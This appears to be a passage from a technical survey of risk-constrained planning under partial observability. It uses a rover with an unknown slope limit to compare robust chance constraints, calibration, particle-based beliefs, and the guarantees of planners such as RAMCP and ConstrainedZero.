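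Tree search can handle worst cases, at least when the agent sees its state. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) computes each node's value using the worst rewards and transitions from a set of models, and according to its analysis, this need not slow convergence. With a fixed hidden constraint, however, taking the worst case separately at each node can be far too cautious. Suppose exactly one of two corridors is forbidden, and the robot tosses a coin, going left on heads and right on tails. Its risk is 0.5 under every prior. Taking the worst case at each node means treating the left corridor as forbidden after heads and the right one as forbidden after tails, which gives a risk of 1.

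### Distributionally robust chance constraints

A distributionally robust chance constraint covers errors in the whole model at once. It requires the bound to hold for every distribution $Q$ within a distance $\rho$ of the planner's distribution $P$:

$$\sup_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le\rho} Q(\text{violation}) \le \Delta$$

One choice for $D$ is total variation, the largest difference between two models' probabilities for the same event. If $D$ is total variation on the joint distribution of the slope limit and the scan report, the scan plan's worst-case risk rises to $0.02+\rho$. The detour still has no risk, since both candidate limits allow it. With a bound of 0.1, the planner can accept the scan plan only if $\rho$ is at most 0.08.

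If the scan still identifies lax limits correctly 90% of the time, the model with both errors in the table is 0.30 away from the planner's. A designer who included it would calculate a worst-case risk of 0.32, although the actual risk is 0.20. The rover would then take the detour and lose 3.44 in expected reward if the original model was right.

Under this kind of robustness, the planner also gains little from gathering information. A second scan lowers the computed risk from 0.02 to 0.002 but leaves $\rho$ unchanged. The designer can avoid this by specifying the possible errors instead of a general distance. Suppose the prior on "strict" is at most 0.5 and each scan independently catches at least 60% of strict limits. Requiring one "lax" report gives a worst-case risk of 0.20, and requiring two gives 0.08, which meets the bound of 0.1. If the scanner repeats its mistakes, the risk is still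 0.20 after the second scan.

### Calibration on held-out cases

Calibration compares the planner's predictions with cases that the designer didn't use to build the model. Suppose the scanner gives higher scores to ground that looks safer, and the designer tests it at 19 sites known to have a strict limit. The rover then drives the direct route only if the new site scores higher than all 19. If the new site also has a strict limit and is otherwise comparable to the test sites, each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the rover drives onto a forbidden slope with probability at most 1/20, or 0.05. This bound requires neither a prior nor a model of the scanner's errors.

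This guarantee averages over the choice of test sites and fails if the new soil is unlike any of them. A high threshold also rejects lax sites. If the threshold let through 5% of strict sites and 60% of lax ones, scanning would earn 5.94 on average. If it let through only 10% of lax sites, the average would fall to 3.54, and the rover would do better to take the detour without scanning.

The designer can also test the complete policy, but this takes many runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 0.05 requires 59 runs without a violation, and showing that it is below 0.01 requires 299. Runs drawn from the planner's own model check only the planner's calculations, because they contain the same errors as the model.

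### Tests for a missing hypothesis

A belief can look normal even when none of the candidates fits the evidence. Suppose the rover scans ten times and gets five reports of each kind. This result is equally likely under both limits, so the probability of "strict" stays at 0.2. But the scanner should be right about nine times in ten, so the chance of five or more errors is only 0.0016 under either limit. A planner that also monitored how well its best candidate fit the data would detect the problem. The mismatch was easier to detect for the robot arm that added a second box to its model, because no single box could explain its contact at all.

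A designer can build the check into the belief by reserving some probability for "something else", a hypothesis under which the direct route is forbidden and reports are equally likely to be "strict" or "lax". If this hypothesis starts with probability 0.03, five reports of each kind raise it to 0.84. Including the hypothesis at 0.03 also raises the scan plan's computed risk from 0.02 to 0.034, which rules out the plan under a bound of 0.03. If "something else" might forbid the detour as well, no plan has a risk below 0.03 at the start, and the designer has to decide whether the rover may move at all.

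A separate test avoids that permanent addition to the risk but produces false alarms. The rover also needs a safe response to any alarm, such as stopping to ask an operator. Neither method can detect a missing constraint that predicts the same observations as one of the candidates.

### More hidden states and lost particles

Even with a correct model, the planner has to approximate. Adding $\theta$ multiplies the number of hidden states by the number of candidate constraints. A maze with 67,584 states grows to 675,840 with ten candidates, and to about 69 million with ten separate rules that may each hold or not. Since $\theta$ is fixed, the computation for a belief update grows only in proportion to the number of candidates, but the planner has to repeat the update at every belief in its tree.

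If the planner represents the belief by $N$ independent samples, it misses a hypothesis of probability $q$ with probability

$$(1-q)^N.$$

With 200 samples, a hypothesis of probability 0.01 is missing about 13% of the time. The omission hardly affects the computed risk at first, but it can matter a great deal after new observations. Two independent "strict" reports from the 90% scanner should raise the hypothesis's probability from 0.01 to 0.45, but if it has no samples, its estimated probability stays at zero.

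A larger set helps, but resampling can still lose the hypothesis. With 500 samples, about five represent it at the start, and the chance that none do is below 1%. If the planner then resamples at random ten times without new evidence about $\theta$, the number of copies drifts, and the hypothesis disappears roughly 40% of the time. A safer method stores an exact probability for each candidate and a separate set of position samples under each one. Ten candidates with 500 samples each require 5,000 samples in total, so the designer has to accept a slower search or fewer candidates.

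*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* treats the sample-based belief update as deterministic and leaves the correction to future work. Its experiments use 500 samples. Even if all 500 are safe, they show only that the risk at that belief is below about 0.006, with 95% confidence.

Some planners consider only the most likely observation after each action. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints*, call this highly unrealistic, particularly when uncertainty is large. It can also make a planner undervalue observations. Suppose the limit is strict with probability 0.6 and the risk bound is 0.1. The most likely report from a scan is "strict", after which the rover would take the detour, so the planner values scanning at 3 and skips it.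 A planner that considers both reports finds that scanning earns 5.52 at a risk of 0.06.

### Guarantees from an interrupted search

RAO* can underestimate the risk of its plan if it runs out of time, while risk-aware POMCP (RAMCP), from *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, errs in the other direction. Its upper bound on the risk of too low a payoff after action $a$ follows from the bounds $U_o$ after each observation:

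$$U_a = 1-\sum_o p_o\,(1-U_o)$$

Anything unexplored has $U_o=1$. If an action has two equally likely observations and the search has found certain success after only one of them, the action's bound is 0.5.

Let $u$ be the lowest risk bound at the start when the first search ends, and let $\alpha$ be the permitted risk. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the rest of the run fails with probability at most $\max\{u,\alpha\}$. If $u$ is above $\alpha$, the algorithm can report that it has not found an acceptable plan, and it takes the action with the lowest risk bound. An operator can then decide whether to give it more time.

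Chatterjee and colleagues tested RAMCP on robot mazes, the largest of which had 67,584 states, 43 observations and a horizon of 30 steps. They ran RAMCP 1,000 times at each risk bound, allowing five seconds for the first decision and 0.1 seconds for each later one. In the largest maze, at a permitted risk of 0.41, its average reward was about 1,167, against 645 for a version restricted to deterministic policies. That risk is far higher than a rover operator would accept. They describe the stated risk as approximately a lower bound on the measured risk, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem that makes it an upper bound.

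RAMCP computes exact beliefs for the histories it uses in the guarantee, and this is the main obstacle to a faster search. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest replacing the exact beliefs with samples, which would weaken the guarantees. But exact beliefs help when a constraint is unknown, because they can't drop a rare candidate.

Zhitnikov and Indelman's anytime search has a narrower guarantee, which covers only the observations it has sampled. Whenever the search stops, every belief in its tree has at least a probability $\delta$ of being safe. Vulcan's guarantee after an interruption is also limited to the explored tree. In a one-dimensional navigation test with only 15 passes through the tree, the anytime search had no collisions in 70 runs, while a planner whose constraint holds only once the search has converged had 16. No collisions in 70 runs is compatible with a true collision rate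 of up to about 4%.

A harder test, in which a robot pushes a puck towards a goal, shows how much the unsampled observations matter. These results are for the version that keeps unsafe samples in the belief, with 20 runs at each setting:

| Required probability of being safe ($\delta$) | Also checks the belief before each observation | Runs without a violation | Runs in which the puck reached the goal |
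|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | yes | 30% | 85% |
| 0.7 | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 0.7 | no | 30% | 90% |
| 1.0 | yes | 100% | 0% |
| 1.0 | no | 20% | 90% |

In the last row, every belief in the tree was completely safe according to its samples, yet four runs in five broke the constraint. The check on the predicted belief prevented this, but the robot then never got the puck to the goal. In two mapping tests with $\delta$ at 0.8, 36% and 40% of runs ended in a collision. These rates don't contradict the constraint, which limits the risk at each belief, not over the whole run.

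The method also needs a limit on how far the robot can stray from its intended motion. If the model allows arbitrarily large errors and $\delta$ is 1, a long enough search eventually samples a violation after every action and deletes every action. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore cut off the extremes of the motion model, reasoning that a real robot can't move arbitrarily far in one step, but an unexpected skid could still exceed the cut-off.

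### Learned estimates of failure

Moss and colleagues train ConstrainedZero's neural network on simulated runs, labelling each step by whether a failure occurs from then on. When the planner acts, it improves the network's estimates with a tree search.

The search starts with the designer's bound $\Delta_0$ as its threshold for acceptable risk, then adjusts the threshold at each belief. If an action's estimated risk exceeds the threshold, the search raises the threshold by $\eta(1-\Delta_0)$. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold by $\eta\Delta_0$. The parameter $\eta$ sets how fast the threshold changes. With a bound of 0.01, each increase is 99 times as large as each decrease. The search keeps the threshold within the range of estimated risks, so that at least one action always passes, and never uses a value below $\Delta_0$. The planner can therefore choose an action whose estimated risk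 exceeds the bound when it finds nothing safer.

| Version | Failures in localisation (target 1%) | Failures in aircraft collision avoidance (target 1%) | Failures in carbon dioxide storage (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Fixed threshold | 66% | 3% | 69% |
| Search without the network | 1% | 32% | 100% |

The full planner matched its targets in 100 runs per problem, though one failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate of over 4%. Surprisingly, a fixed threshold did much worse, possibly because the action-selection formula scores every action zero when none passes the threshold, so the choice no longer depends on risk.

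The adjustment borrows from conformal inference, a family of calibration methods, but it uses the planner's own risk estimates instead of real outcomes from held-out cases. It can't correct a wrong prior or a wrong simulator. Zhitnikov and Indelman object that nobody knows how much error the difference between simulated and real data causes, or how large the network must be to estimate the risk exactly. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the threshold with approximate estimates may cause deviations from the target, despite the convergence theory behind the adjustment.

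An unknown constraint would also make the search overestimate risk in some cases and underestimate it in others. The search combines the current risk $p$ with the later risk $p'$ as $p+(1-p)p'$, which assumes that the two failures are independent. Suppose a plan crosses the same ledge twice with no feedback, and the ledge is forbidden with probability 0.2. The formula gives a risk of 0.36, but the correct figure is 0.2. If the plan instead crosses two of five ledges, exactly one of which is forbidden, the formula again gives 0.36, but the correct figure is 0.4.

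The network also receives only the mean and standard deviation of the belief. Suppose one rover's belief assigns probability 0.2 to a limit of 15 degrees and 0.8 to a limit of 25 degrees, while another's assigns 0.5 each to 19 and 27 degrees. Both beliefs have a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of 4, so the network returns the same estimate for both. But a 20-degree slope exceeds the limit with probability 0.2 under the first belief and 0.5 under the second. Giving the network the probability of each candidate limit would remove this problem.

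### Work from 2025 and 2026

Faster search would leave more time for extra candidates and samples. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) runs many simulations in parallel without making them wait for one another, and reports at least a twentyfold gain in efficiency over an earlier parallel solver. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (Kim and Kurniawati, 2025) samples long futures and proves that the loss in performance depends on the average sampling error instead of the largest one. The paper tests the method on a helicopter emergency in Corsica that took about 150 planning steps. A guarantee based on average error may be too weak for safety, because a large error at a single belief can make the planner miss a forbidden slope.

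Earlier theory described how POMCP-style tree search behaves as the number of simulations grows without limit. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) gives probabilistic guarantees for a finite number, and *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) does so for tail risk, which concerns the worst outcomes. An operator could use such results to decide how much to add to an estimated risk when the search stops early, but the results don't correct a wrong prior.

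*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) questions whether one search should handle both reward and safety, because safety often requires very frequent decisions, while good performance requires long plans with coarser steps. A separate safety controller could react quickly to a slipping wheel, but it would still need information about the slope limit, and the long-range planner would still have to decide whether to scan.

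Some newer results on constraints limit costs rather than probabilities, or assume that the agent sees its state. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), a near-optimal constrained policy has an expected cost of 0.684, just under the limit of about 0.692, and a reward of 3.426. Without the constraint, the reward rises to 3.898 and the cost to 1.302. An agent that sees its state can get a reward of 4.162 within the limit. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) bounds probabilities and treats the effects of actions as unknown, but its agent sees its state.

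When a planner learns its entire model from data, the risk bound is only as reliable as that model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) describes a planner that enforces safety in a learned model "rather than in the environment". Its training data must include violations as well as safe behaviour, and each observation must include the measured distance to the nearest violation. A rover with an unknown slope limit can't measure that distance, because it can't work out from the angle of the ground how many degrees of margin remain.
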